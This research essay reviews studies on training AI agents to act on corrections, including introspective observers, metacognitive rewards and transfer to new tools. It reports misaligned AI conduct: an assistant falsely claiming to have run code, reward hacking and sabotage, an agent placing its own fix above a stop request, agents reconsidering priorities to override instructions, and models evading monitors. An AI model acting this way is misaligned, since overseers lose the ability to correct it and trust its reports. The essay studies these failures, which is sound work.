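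The trial covered 153 runs in two scenarios, one about debugging and one about conflicting priorities. Success rose from 27% without the mentor to 54% with it. MURST's *The Philosophy Behind Vibe Check* also reports that harmful actions fell from about 83% to 42%, and recommends interrupting 10% to 20% of steps.

The evidence is weaker than the doubling suggests. Going from 27% to 54% multiplies the odds of success by about 3.2, but the abstract reports a pooled odds ratio of only 1.98, with "CMH = 0.099". CMH is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the two conditions within each scenario and then combines the results. The 0.099 is presumably its p-value. If so, a mentor with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten, so the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The pooled ratio may be lower than 3.2 because a larger share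 of the runs with the mentor used the easier scenario.

Nobody trained an agent in this trial. The training proposals appear in the software's documentation, where PV-Bhat, in *Agent Prompting Strategies*, complains that agents tend to treat the mentor's feedback as one more piece of data. The guide suggests five remedies:

- examples of agents that stop and redirect their thinking after feedback
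- a reward, during RLHF, for taking the feedback into account and changing course
- "metacognitive pre-training", which would add self-questioning to the pre-training text
- training that presents the mentor as a collaborator, not an examiner
- training on when to override the feedback and when to use it

The guide gives no results for any of them. Without the last item, which is easy to overlook, the others could produce an agent that changes course whenever anyone interrupts.

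Interruptions can also do serious damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a critic that was very good at predicting failure. Its AUROC was 0.94, which means that it would rank a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one 94% of the time. When the critic intervened, one model's success rate fell by 26 percentage points, while another's barely changed. Interventions can rescue failing runs, but they can also disrupt runs that were going well. The net effect is roughly

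change in success = (1 − s) · f · r − s · g · d

Here s is the success rate without interventions, f and g are the shares of failing and successful runs that the critic interrupts, r is the share of interrupted failing runs that recover, and d is the share of interrupted successful runs that then fail. Suppose s is 60%, f is 90%, and r is 20%. The recovered runs add 7 points to the success rate. If the critic also raises a false alarm at 5% of steps, it interrupts 64% of successful 20-step runs at least once. If half of those then fail, they subtract 19 points.

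Both r and d depend on the agent as well as the critic. If the hypothesis is right, training in self-monitoring should raise r, because the agent can find its error, and lower d, because it can tell when it hasn't made one.

Reflection alone may not make agents take correction better. *Let It Go* describes agents that settle on a fluent, consistent story about their task and then interpret new evidence to fit it. It reports that user corrections and reflection often fail to dislodge the story because they may inherit the same false premise. If the travel agent reflects on whether it has followed the cancellation rules correctly, it may conclude that it has, and carry on in the wrong account. Shehata and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Attention Stability Boundary*, describe a related failure, the "Attention Latch", in which the earlier conversation overrides an update. They propose a metacognitive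 protocol to fix it. But if a long history is the problem, adding reflection based on that history could make it worse.

### Training a model to judge itself

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state confidence that matches their behaviour. They estimated a model's underlying confidence by asking it the same question several times. For example, a model that gives the same birthplace in nine out of ten answers should state a confidence of about 0.9. They call this match faithful calibration.

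They used GRPO, with rewards for faithful confidence, correct answers and a few other qualities. Their addition was to have the model predict how faithful its own confidence scores would prove, and to compare this prediction with the measured result:

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

F_gold is the share of sentences in which the stated confidence was close to the underlying one, and F_pred is the model's guess at that share. When an answer earns more reward for faithfulness than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the guess is more accurate. Suppose two answers are both 0.2 above average. If the model's guess for the first was exactly right, Z is 1 and the advantage becomes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it guessed 0.9 for the second when the true share was 0.4, Z is 0.75 and the advantage becomes 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35. Training doesn't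 adjust the advantage of below-average answers, so a model can't earn extra reward by accurately predicting that its answer is bad.

Training started with some supervised examples of the answer format, then used 2,000 trivia questions. The table gives average calibration over ten sets of questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
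|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The feedback clearly helped, especially for Qwen. Ordinary training improved Qwen's calibration on the trivia questions but worsened it on six of the other nine sets. Accuracy was about the same with either kind of training.

But an agent can report its confidence faithfully and still be wrong. If the travel agent opens the first Anna Berg's account in ten attempts out of ten, its underlying confidence is 100%, and it should report that even though the account is the wrong one. A perfectly faithful agent could therefore be the overconfident one in the arithmetic above. Liu and colleagues included a reward for matching confidence to actual accuracy, but on their measure of that match, Llama did worse with metacognitive feedback than with ordinary training (an error of 0.26 against 0.20). They measured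 calibration and accuracy but did not test what a model does when somebody disputes its answer. They also urge caution about giving better metacognition to more autonomous systems, which may need more oversight.

*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards a model for predictions about its own reasoning and measures success in mathematics. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 29.5% to 36.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 23.8% to 25.9% on AIME 2025, a gain well within the variation between runs. Several other methods in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) aim to stop models from wasting computation by repeating themselves or thinking too long about easy problems. An agent can learn to stop thinking sooner without learning to reconsider when an overseer objects.

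### Learning from finished runs

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, trained agents that take many steps, which makes their experiments more relevant here. After each run, the agent reviews its trajectory. It estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson for later runs. The estimate can earn extra reward:

extra reward = max(0, φ − Φ)

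φ is the agent's estimate of its progress, from 0 to 1, and Φ is the best average success rate it has so far achieved on that task. Suppose at most 25% of its attempts to buy a certain shirt have succeeded. If it now finds the shirt but buys the wrong colour, and judges the task 60% complete, it earns an extra 0.35 for a failed run. This helps when hardly any run succeeds and ordinary GRPO has nothing to learn from. But the agent is marking its own work, so it could also learn to produce runs that only look more complete.

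The lessons go into a memory, and half of the training runs for each task begin with lessons from similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen 2.5 7B and tested the agents on household tasks in a text world, on WebShop and on two puzzle games. The full method beat GRPO everywhere, raising success from 77.3% to 95.6% on the household tasks and from 11.2% to 38.3% on Sokoban, where a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. On WebShop they also published the steps in between:

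| Training | WebShop success |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO, with rewards discounted over the run | 74.7% |
| The same, plus extra reward for progress | 79.7% |
| Full method, reflection by prompting alone | 78.9% |
| Full method, reflection also trained | 82.3% |

Discounting, which involves no reflection, produced 7.8 of the 15.4 points gained by the full method. Reflection seems to have helped too, but it perhaps accounts for only half of the gain. Poorly chosen lessons can evidently mislead an agent even when they are its own, just as a mentor's advice can. When the agent retrieved lessons only by their similarity to the current task, success fell from 74.7% to 70.1%, although the results of those runs varied a lot.

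The reward for good reflection multiplies the task reward by 1 if the agent correctly predicted whether it had succeeded, and by 0 otherwise. If failed runs earn nothing, an agent that correctly recognises its failure also earns nothing, and one that always predicts success earns the maximum. Zhang and colleagues found that trained reflection remained accurate during training while untrained reflection got worse. But a habit of predicting success would also have become more accurate as the agent succeeded more often, and recognising failure is the part of reflection that matters for using corrections. Training reflection did not always help task performance either, and it lowered a Llama model's success on Sokoban from 39.1% to 24.5%.

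In this method, the agent produces all the feedback itself after the run is over. Zhang and colleagues measured task success, and no overseer corrected an agent mid-task.

### Training a model to report on its own behaviour

An overseer can only correct mistakes she knows about. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a model learns to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role, the observer. The observer shares the model's parameters and can read the whole conversation, but it speaks about the assistant in the third person. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code. It repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer answered that the assistant had not run the code.

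The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B in two stages. In the supervised stage, the observer practised predicting what the assistant would do with a request, and explaining answers shaped by a hidden instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate. In the reinforcement learning stage, it earned rewards for predicting how the assistant's behaviour would change if the request changed, and for picking out the assistant's likely answer from those of other models. The correct answers came from samples of the assistant's actual behaviour, so the observer earned no reward for answers that were plausible but wrong. Between these steps, further training kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

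They then tested whether the observer could detect sycophancy, lies under pressure, cheating on programming tasks and other misconduct:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant after training in honesty | 0.864 |
| Larger model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Model that interprets the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |

After the observer's training, the assistant's own answers also improved, from 0.776 to 0.892, and the researchers can't say why. The assistant's misconduct might have become more obvious, but that probably explains little of the gain, because the larger model that reads transcripts improved only from 0.828 to 0.848.

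These results count against one of the arguments for outside mentors. MURST says that oversight must come from a separate system and compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Those theorems concern formal proof and don't prevent a model from noticing that it has opened the wrong account. In the observer experiment, sharing parameters with the assistant was an advantage. Two larger models trained on the same data but judging the assistant from outside scored only 0.684 and 0.647.

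The observer could expose an agent that apologises without changing course. The employee could ask the observer whether the agent has really restored the hotel room, and send another correction if it hasn't. However, the researchers tested yes-or-no judgements about misconduct, on one model, with only 40 examples of cheating. They did not test whether the assistant behaves better after somebody confronts it with the observer's report. They also advise developers not to reward the assistant according to those reports, because it might learn to evade the observer. That advice rules out rewarding the agent when the observer judges that it has truly acted on a correction, which would otherwise be an attractive way to train uptake.

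### Measuring the missing link

None of these experiments measured whether agents acted on corrections, so the hypothesis has not been tested directly. Researchers could test it with Zou and colleagues' replay method by comparing an agent given metacognitive training with one given an equal amount of ordinary training, running each with and without the correction.

Suppose the agent with metacognitive training notices more mistakes by itself and completes 50% of the tasks without correction and 70% with it, while the other agent completes 30% and 60%. Out of 100 tasks, correction lets the first agent complete 20 of the 50 it would otherwise have failed, or 40%. It lets the other agent complete 30 of 70, or 43%. In this example, metacognitive training made the agent better at the tasks but no better at taking correction, although someone comparing only the final scores of 70% and 60% might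 conclude that it had improved both.

The test should also include false corrections, because an agent that doubts itself more may give up correct work more easily.

### Self-correction in the pre-training text

Metacognitive pre-training would begin long before an agent uses a booking system. One reason to start early is that ordinary text may contain too few examples of people correcting their mistakes. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people rarely publish a wrong sentence followed by its correction, because they delete the mistake. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o still answered that its solution was right even when the user told it which line contained the error.

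The experiments tested this idea with models trained only on computer-generated primary-school arithmetic problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school and in each of its studios. The most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before calculating the ones it depends on. Because a program writes the problems, it can also insert and correct such mistakes with complete reliability.

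Ye and colleagues started with models trained only on correct solutions. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the quantity it had just named could be calculated yet. The probe was right 99% of the time overall, and it detected about 60% of the model's mistakes. So information about the mistake was often present in the model when it went on to finish the faulty step. Whenever the probe detected an error, they sent the model back one sentence, up to ten times per problem. Accuracy improved, but the model could only try again at random.

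Next they put mistakes into the pre-training text, each followed immediately by a correction, roughly in the form "A leads to B; no, that was wrong, A leads to C". Models trained on this text were much more accurate than the ones that only went back and tried again, and also more accurate than models trained on the same amount of text without errors. Even when about half of the steps contained an inserted error, the models rarely made such errors themselves. Within a reasonable range, adding more errors improved the results.

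Adding the correction data after pre-training worked less well. Ye and colleagues took models pre-trained only on correct solutions and fine-tuned them with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy did not improve significantly, however much correction data they used. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked, given enough data, but they note that this resembles continued pre-training. They conclude that a pre-trained model can easily learn to detect errors but not to correct them, so correction data should be included in pre-training.

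The observer experiment fits this conclusion, since it also used LoRA and taught a model to detect misconduct, not to repair it. But pre-training can't be the only way to teach correction, because Klissarov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve how pre-trained models use feedback. This may be because ordinary text, unlike the problems Ye and colleagues used, includes forum arguments, software histories and other records of people correcting each other, so later training can build on what models learned from them.

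The arithmetic experiments also differ greatly from the travel agent's case. In the experiments, the correction comes from the model itself, one sentence after the error, and is always right. A false step in a solution does no harm, while a cancelled flight may do a great deal. One useful similarity is that the model can't delete its wrong sentence, just as an agent's mistaken actions remain in its prompt. But these models learned only from arithmetic problems, so the experiments don't show how much correction data a general corpus would need.

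A corpus for mid-task correction would have to be richer. Nobody seems to have specified one in detail, but it could draw on incident reports, debugging logs and help-desk conversations, or on simulated agent runs. Each record would follow someone who makes a mistake during a task and either notices it or is told about it. It would show which conclusions the person dropped, which they kept, what they repaired and what they could no longer repair. For the wrong-account case, the record might include the check of both customers' addresses, the call to the hotel and the honest message to the first Anna Berg. Some records should show a person who checks an objection, finds it mistaken and leaves the work unchanged.

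Examples of agents correcting themselves might not be hard to make. Ye and colleagues made artificial corrections by taking a random later step of a solution, inserting it too early, and following it with the step that belonged there. In their setting, this worked almost as well as carefully designed errors. A developer could similarly insert an action from later in an agent's run and have the agent withdraw it, although this would mostly teach the agent not to act too soon.

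Developers could also add the material during mid-training, the stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a model sees the correct answer to a problem, compares two attempts at it, and explains which one reasons more reliably. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, where it has to solve problems without seeing the answer. The comparison task is rather like an agent's situation after a correction, because the model knows something about the right result and has to find where the reasoning went wrong. But the model is only reviewing attempts, and does not have to abandon a task partway through.

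### Agents that reconsider too much

An agent that learns to ask whether its current step serves the task may also ask whether the task is worth doing, or whether it should care about the employee's instructions as much as it does. It may then consider what it would do with different priorities, and adopt those priorities. This could change how much priority it gives to correction. The travel agent might reason that Anna Berg will lose money on a non-refundable flight, decide that protecting customers matters more than obeying employees, and leave the booking in place.

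This danger arises only if the agent habitually imagines having other priorities and its present ones are unstable enough for the exercise to change them. An agent with firm priorities can consider alternatives at length and still keep its own. Even unstable priorities may never change if the agent only does tasks like comparing hotel prices, which give it no occasion to revise them. Metacognitive training adds the habit, but none of the methods above makes the priorities firmer. As a result, an agent could accept correction in short tests but change its mind after hours of reflection on a real task.

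Agents could be trained to question anything, but to bring doubts about the goal to the overseer instead of acting on them. This would be more practical than training them to question their facts and methods but not their goals, because these are hard to separate. For example, if an employee asks for a cancellation that will lose a customer money, a good agent should notice the loss, which is relevant to whether the employee really wants the cancellation.

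Another possibility is to confine the monitoring to a role with no ability to act, as in the observer experiment. There, the observer's answers stay out of the assistant's context, so they can't affect what it does next. This prevents the observer's reflections from changing the agent's priorities, but the agent also gains nothing from them until an overseer reads the report and sends a correction.

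Reviewing its priorities could just as well make an agent more obedient. Kimi K3 might not have put its finished fix ahead of a stop request it had confirmed as genuine if it had been in the habit of doing this. Whether reflection helps or harms therefore depends on which priorities the agent keeps afterward. A developer could test this by prompting an agent to reconsider its goals at several points in a long run and then telling it to stop.

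## Does the training carry over to new tools?

Developers can simulate only a few systems for training, but a deployed agent may use dozens. Suppose the travel company has trained its agent in a simulated booking system, where the employee who set the task typed every correction. The agent responds well to corrections such as "That's the wrong account". Its next job may differ from its training in at least four ways.

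### Four kinds of transfer

An agent may face a new task with a tool it has already used. For example, an agent that practised on cancellations might be changing the names on tickets when the employee objects. It has to work out which changes depended on the mistake, but it has already learned how the booking system reverses a change.

Suppose an agent trained on a booking system now issues refunds through a payment system that is new to it. In the booking system, it could reinstate a room with one command, but the payment system has no such command for refunds, because reversing one means charging the card again with the customer's consent. An agent that has learned to reverse its steps immediately might charge the card without asking.

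With a new tool, a correction may arrive through a new channel. An employee might refuse to approve a refund and give "wrong customer" as the reason, or the payment system might return an error because the name on the card doesn't match. An agent that fully repairs its mistakes after a typed correction may still treat the refusal as an obstacle and try to make the same refund another way.

Finally, corrections may come from a new overseer, such as the employee's manager or a supervising model. If every correction in training came from one person, the agent never had to judge who was entitled to correct it.

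Success in training does not show which of these changes the agent can handle, because very different rules would earn the same reward there:

| Rule the agent may have learned | New task | New tool | New channel | New overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstate the last bookings when the employee types an objection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reverse whatever followed from the mistake, using the booking system's commands, when the employee types an objection | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
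| Reverse it in any system when anyone types an objection | Works | Works | Fails | Obeys anyone who can type |
| Reverse it in any system when any text objects | Works | Works | Works | Obeys anyone, including forgers |

An agent could recognise an error from the payment system as a correction and still not know how to reverse a refund, so success with a new channel doesn't imply success with a new tool either.

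### New tasks

Most of the published evidence concerns new tasks. Bezalel and colleagues trained small Llama models to revise their writing after automatic criticism, and kept several tasks out of training. In one, the model had to find a word that used every letter on a list. In another, it had to sort students into groups based on whom they did and did not want to be with. The table shows average success rates in percent after repeated attempts with criticism.

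| Model and training | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untrained | 68.8 | 55.4 |
| Llama 2, one task, with criticism | 73.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2, five tasks, no criticism | 70.7 | 52.4 |
| Llama 2, five tasks, with criticism | 74.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3, untrained | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3, one task, with criticism | 92.8 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3, five tasks, no criticism | 87.3 | 84.0 |
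| Llama 3, five tasks, with criticism | 90.8 | 85.2 |

Models trained on a single task did no better on unseen tasks than untrained models. Training on five tasks partly carried over to unseen ones. Llama 2 gained 5.8 points on the training tasks and 3.1 on the unseen tasks, while Llama 3 gained 4.5 and 1.0. Llama 3 had more room to improve on the unseen tasks, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain its small gain there. Llama 3 also beat both controls on three harder unseen tasks, two of which involved programming.

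Klissarov and colleagues found that training carried over between more distant domains. After training on mathematics dialogues, Gemma 3 12B improved on later turns of programming problems, but ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers barely helped. They report that training Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics also helped it with logic puzzles and mazes. The model that gave the feedback revealed the answer in fewer than 1% of cases, so leaked answers can explain little of the improvement.

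They attribute the improvement to greater "in-context plasticity", meaning that the trained models changed their answers where untrained ones tended to repeat them. This is useful when the feedback is right, but in both experiments the models received feedback only after an imperfect answer, so they never learned that an objection can be wrong. They may also have carried over a habit of changing any answer that somebody criticises, which neither experiment tested for.

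The metacognitive feedback of Liu and colleagues transferred most evenly. The trivia questions used in training came from a set called PopQA. The table shows the models' calibration on PopQA separately from their average on the nine other sets, which included mathematics and science. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model and training | PopQA | Nine other sets |
|---|---|---|
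| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Ordinary training of Qwen looks like a clear success on PopQA alone, so a test on new tasks is necessary. With metacognitive feedback, almost all of the gain carried over. The choice of training questions mattered little, since training on three other sets instead of PopQA gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81. However, the models used no tools, and the other sets were not entirely unfamiliar because the supervised stage had covered the answer format across tasks.

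*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gave models tools and trained them on examples that explained when a step needed a code interpreter, a web search or a question to the user, and when the model's own knowledge was enough. The trained models then answered new kinds of questions with the same tools. On MINTQA, a test of recent and obscure facts, Llama 3.1 8B made 4.03 tool calls per question before training and 1.06 afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%, although those percentages imply a sample of only 97 questions. On simpler arithmetic problems, its tool calls fell from 2.53 to 0.76 per question, with almost the same accuracy.

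The trained models therefore still considered whether a tool was necessary when given new tasks. But they had learned less about what to do after a call went wrong. Qian and colleagues report that the models still neglected tool feedback, which caused failed calls, particularly with the code tool.

### New tools

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning with one set of actions helps with another. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B agent in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The four were WebShop, Sokoban, a simulated household called ALFWorld and a simulated laboratory called SciWorld. Moving between them changes the actions, observations and goals, so this is a harder test than giving the agent a new tool for a familiar job.

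In early experiments, the agent's scores in the other environments fell as its score in the training environment rose. Liu, Guan and colleagues looked for training conditions that limit this loss. They found that agents tended to score better elsewhere when the training environment gave them more information to read at each step, and when it made a successful course of action harder to plan.

| Training environment | Information per step | Planning difficulty | Performance elsewhere |
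|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | High | Low | Medium |
| Sokoban | High | High | High |
| ALFWorld | Low | Medium | Low |
| SciWorld | Medium | High | High |

A realistic setting mattered less than one might expect. Training on Sokoban prepared the agent for the laboratory better than training in the household did, even though the household and the laboratory involve similar actions. For the travel company, training on a second booking system might work less well than training on an unrelated but more demanding program.

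Four environments are too few to show which properties matter, because many other differences between them would fit the same ranking. The other environments were also not completely new to the agent. The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu, Guan and colleagues first trained it for 20 steps in WebShop, which raised its success there to 34.4%. They also made another version that additionally learned from expert runs in SciWorld. Their experiments mainly show how well an agent keeps existing skills when it is trained on something else. An agent could still know how to use the payment system after correction training, yet fail to apply what that training taught when using it.

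Tools also differ in how clearly their output shows that something is wrong. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, looked for signs that coding agents had overlooked such output. The agents all had the same commands for searching, editing and running code, but worked in three programming languages. They repeated a failed call, with the same error and without having changed anything relevant, 0.68 times per 100 steps in Python, 0.07 in C++ and 0.01 in Java. They persisted with nearly the same sequence of actions most often in Java, at 3.53 times per 100 steps, compared with 2.21 in Python and 2.07 in C++.

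The study doesn't compare one tool with another, and its detectors raised many false alarms. Still, the same set of commands led to very different mistakes depending on the material, and agents responded differently to reminders about different mistakes. After a reminder about repeated failures, agents made a useful change in 100 of 110 valid cases. After a reminder about a stuck strategy, they did so in 699 of 1,134. When they had issued the same call three times in a row, they stopped for good in only 20 of 164 cases. If a new tool produces more of the mistakes that agents tend not to fix after a reminder, agents will act on a smaller share of corrections there, even if the training has carried over fully.

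### From chat to agent tasks

The main evidence against easy transfer comes from a study of a different problem, reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program's tests report success without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about such tricks, either through documents added to its training text or through hints in its prompt. They then trained it in coding environments that came from Anthropic's real training process and allowed these tricks.

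The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways it had never been rewarded for, including attempting sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. After this training, the model behaved well in tests that resembled those chats but continued to misbehave in agent tasks.

A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the RLHF had worked. Most experiments on using feedback also train and test models in dialogue, where nothing has to be reversed. A model that has learned to say "You're right, I'll check the account" in a chat may not check it when it is working in a booking system and has already made three cancellations. Training with tools also teaches agents to finish tasks, and chat training might not remove that habit, just as it didn't remove the cheating.

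The result may not apply directly to corrections, for two reasons. RLHF in that study had to remove bad behaviour the model had learned in agent tasks, which may be harder than teaching a new skill to a model without the bad habit. Agent tasks also differ from chats in their goals, tools, length and feedback all at once, so the study can't show which difference stopped the transfer.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the earlier part of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One version of Olmo 7B, trained on documents about the tricks, gave misaligned responses 65% of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but only 4% of the time in a test about disrupting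 a monitor and 2.5% on a set of general questions. A second training run of the same model scored 39%, 10% and 3.5%. The framing results would have been hard to predict from the other two, larger families of tests.

These results support testing a trained disposition in many settings, since neither a single test nor an average would have described that model well. They do not settle whether chat training fails to carry over to agent tasks, because Golechha and colleagues gave the Olmo models instruction training before the coding stage and no chat-style RLHF after it.

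### Training data that carries over better

More varied training is the most consistent remedy. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a more diverse set of RLHF prompts was effective against the misbehaviour. In much smaller experiments, Bezalel and colleagues found that training on five tasks carried over, while training on one did not. These results suggest varying the tools and channels in correction training as well as the wording of the messages, although nobody seems to have measured which kind of variety helps most.

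Developers can also make existing environments less tidy. Liu, Guan and colleagues added small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agent read during training, without changing the task. This consistently improved its performance in other environments. The result is better evidence than their comparison of the four environments, because they changed only one property. In the booking system, a developer could add old notes, advertisements and details of unrelated trips to each page.

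Such padding could undermine correction training, because an agent that learns to skip irrelevant text might also skip a correction that appears in an unfamiliar place. The developer could guard against this by placing some real corrections among the padding, but the agent would then need a way to tell them from planted instructions.

Asking the agent to reason step by step during training and testing also helped preserve its performance in other environments, even though it did not always raise the score in the training environment. A developer who looked only at that score might remove the reasoning to save computation and lose this benefit.

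Supervised examples used before reinforcement learning protected the agent's performance in the environments they covered, but performance fell in the environments they left out. If all the examples come from one booking system, they may make the agent worse with a payment system before correction training begins. Including a few examples from many tools would be safer.

*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) argues for choosing mathematics training problems by how much they need a code interpreter. On this argument, emphasising problems where running code really helps should teach the model when a tool is useful instead of superficial features of mathematics problems. For correction training, the same reasoning would favour tasks that an agent can hardly ever complete without the correction.

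### New channels and new overseers

There is much less evidence about transfer between channels. The nearest published result is from Klissarov and colleagues, who report that training on dialogues with a teacher also improved play in Wordle and poker. In Wordle, the player guesses a word and the game marks which letters are right, so the feedback comes from the rules of the game rather than from a teacher. But these marks are always correct and arrive predictably after every guess, while a refused approval request may interrupt an agent when its work seems to be going well.

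In one experiment, Bezalel and colleagues also replaced the detailed criticism with "Your output is incorrect. Please try again." The model did considerably worse than with detailed criticism but still better than an untrained model. Because they used this message in both training and testing, the experiment shows that detail helps but not whether a model trained on one kind of feedback can use another.

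Yang and colleagues compared two formats for the same reminder, without training the agents. They either added it to the tool's output as plain text or put both in a structured data object. Agents made a useful change after 67.8% of the plain reminders and 52.6% of the structured ones. Most of that gap comes from reminders about repeating an identical call, of which 68 were structured and only 16 were plain. Without those, the rates are 71% for plain reminders and 67% for structured ones, so these figures are weak evidence that format matters. The comparison also lacks a matching rate for agents that received no reminder, some of which would have changed course anyway.

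The training experiments above provide no evidence about whether the training carries over to new overseers. The feedback came from a program, a teacher model or the model itself, so the trained model never had to decide whether a new person was entitled to correct it. Training models to rank the sources of their instructions is more relevant, but researchers have to test it with forged corrections as well as genuine ones.

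### The missing experiment

An experiment on held-out tools could start with the booking system, a calendar and a file store. Developers would train an agent on corrections that arrive as typed messages in these three systems. They would keep the payment system and the approval prompt out of training, then test new tasks in four combinations:

| | Typed message | Refused approval |
|---|---|---|
| Booking system, calendar or file store | New task only | New channel |
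| Payment system | New tool | New tool and new channel |

The trained agent needs to be compared with both the untrained agent and an agent that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on the same tasks, but without corrections. Liu, Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can by itself change how well an agent uses other tools, and the second comparison would separate that effect from the effect of practising with corrections.

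Each agent would receive valid corrections in some runs, bad ones in others and none in the rest. A program would score uptake and false acceptance from the later tool calls and the final state of the accounts. Asking before making a serious repair would count as uptake.

The researchers would also have to check that each agent can use the payment system at all. They could give it the repair as an ordinary task from the start, such as "Ask this customer for permission to charge her card again". If the agent fails then, they can learn little about uptake from its failure after a correction.

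The number of runs depends on the rates and on how sure the researchers want to be. For two agents tested on separate tasks, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of runs per agent, and p₁ and p₂ are the two agents' true rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Telling 60% uptake from 50% takes 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385, valid corrections per agent. Telling 90% from 80% takes only about 200, because measured rates vary less between samples when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. Measuring false acceptance requires separate runs, and about 385 bad corrections per agent would again be enough to detect any 10-point difference.

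Three agents, four combinations and three kinds of run make 36 conditions. At 385 runs each, the total is 13,860, about ten times the 1,350 runs of Yang and colleagues. Their 270 runs per condition could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points between rates near 50%, if each condition had used separate tasks.

Giving every agent the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose the trained agent uses the correction in 15% of tasks where the control doesn't, and the reverse happens in 5%. The difference is still 10 points, but about 155 tasks, each run once with each agent, would be enough to detect it. This works only if the agents usually succeed and fail on the same tasks. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the simplest reminder changed the outcome of only 26 of the 270 pairs, though they measured successful software repairs, not uptake.

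Repeating the same few tasks gives less information than running different ones. If the results of five runs of one task have a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much information as 1.7 independent runs, so the experiment would need 1,155 runs per agent instead of 385.

Showing that the training helps less with a new tool than with a familiar one takes even more runs. Suppose training raises uptake from 50% to 70% in the booking system and from 50% to 60% in the payment system. Researchers need about 750 runs in each of the four groups, or 3,000 in all, to detect the 10-point difference between those gains. With 385 runs per group, they might find a significant gain in one system but not the other, but that alone would not show that the gains differ.

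Even 3,000 runs would cover only one new tool, the payment system, which might resemble the booking system or be unusually confusing. Researchers could repeat the training with a different tool held out each time, as Liu, Guan and colleagues did when they rotated the training environment. Researchers should also train each version more than once, since the two Olmo runs at the UK AI Security Institute differed by 26 points on a single test after the same training.

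## Will a trained agent also follow mistaken corrections?

Even a genuine correction from an overseer can be mistaken. The employee who writes "That's the wrong account" may have mixed up the two Anna Bergs while the agent was working in the right account. Most of the training experiments so far included hardly any mistaken feedback, so an agent trained that way may abandon correct work as readily as it repairs errors. Forged messages raise the further problem of who sent them.

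### When deferring pays

Suppose the agent picks the right one of the two accounts in 80% of tasks. The employee checks every task, is right in 90% of them independently of the agent, and objects whenever she disagrees. Out of 100 tasks:

- both are right in 72 (0.8 × 0.9)
- only the employee is right in 18 (0.2 × 0.9)
- only the agent is right in 8 (0.8 × 0.1)
- both are wrong in 2

An agent that always defers ends up in the right account in 90 tasks (72 + 18), and one that never defers does so in 80 (72 + 8). With two accounts to choose from, always deferring beats never deferring exactly when the employee is right more often than the agent.

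The employee objects in 26 tasks, and 18 of those objections (69%) are valid. An agent that investigates each objection therefore beats both fixed policies if it settles more than 69% of them correctly. If it settles 85% correctly, it ends up in the right account in 72 + 0.85 × 26 ≈ 94 tasks.

| Agent right | Employee right | Always defers | Never defers | Judging beats both if correct in more than |
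|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 69% of disagreements |
| 80% | 99% | 99% | 80% | 96% of disagreements |
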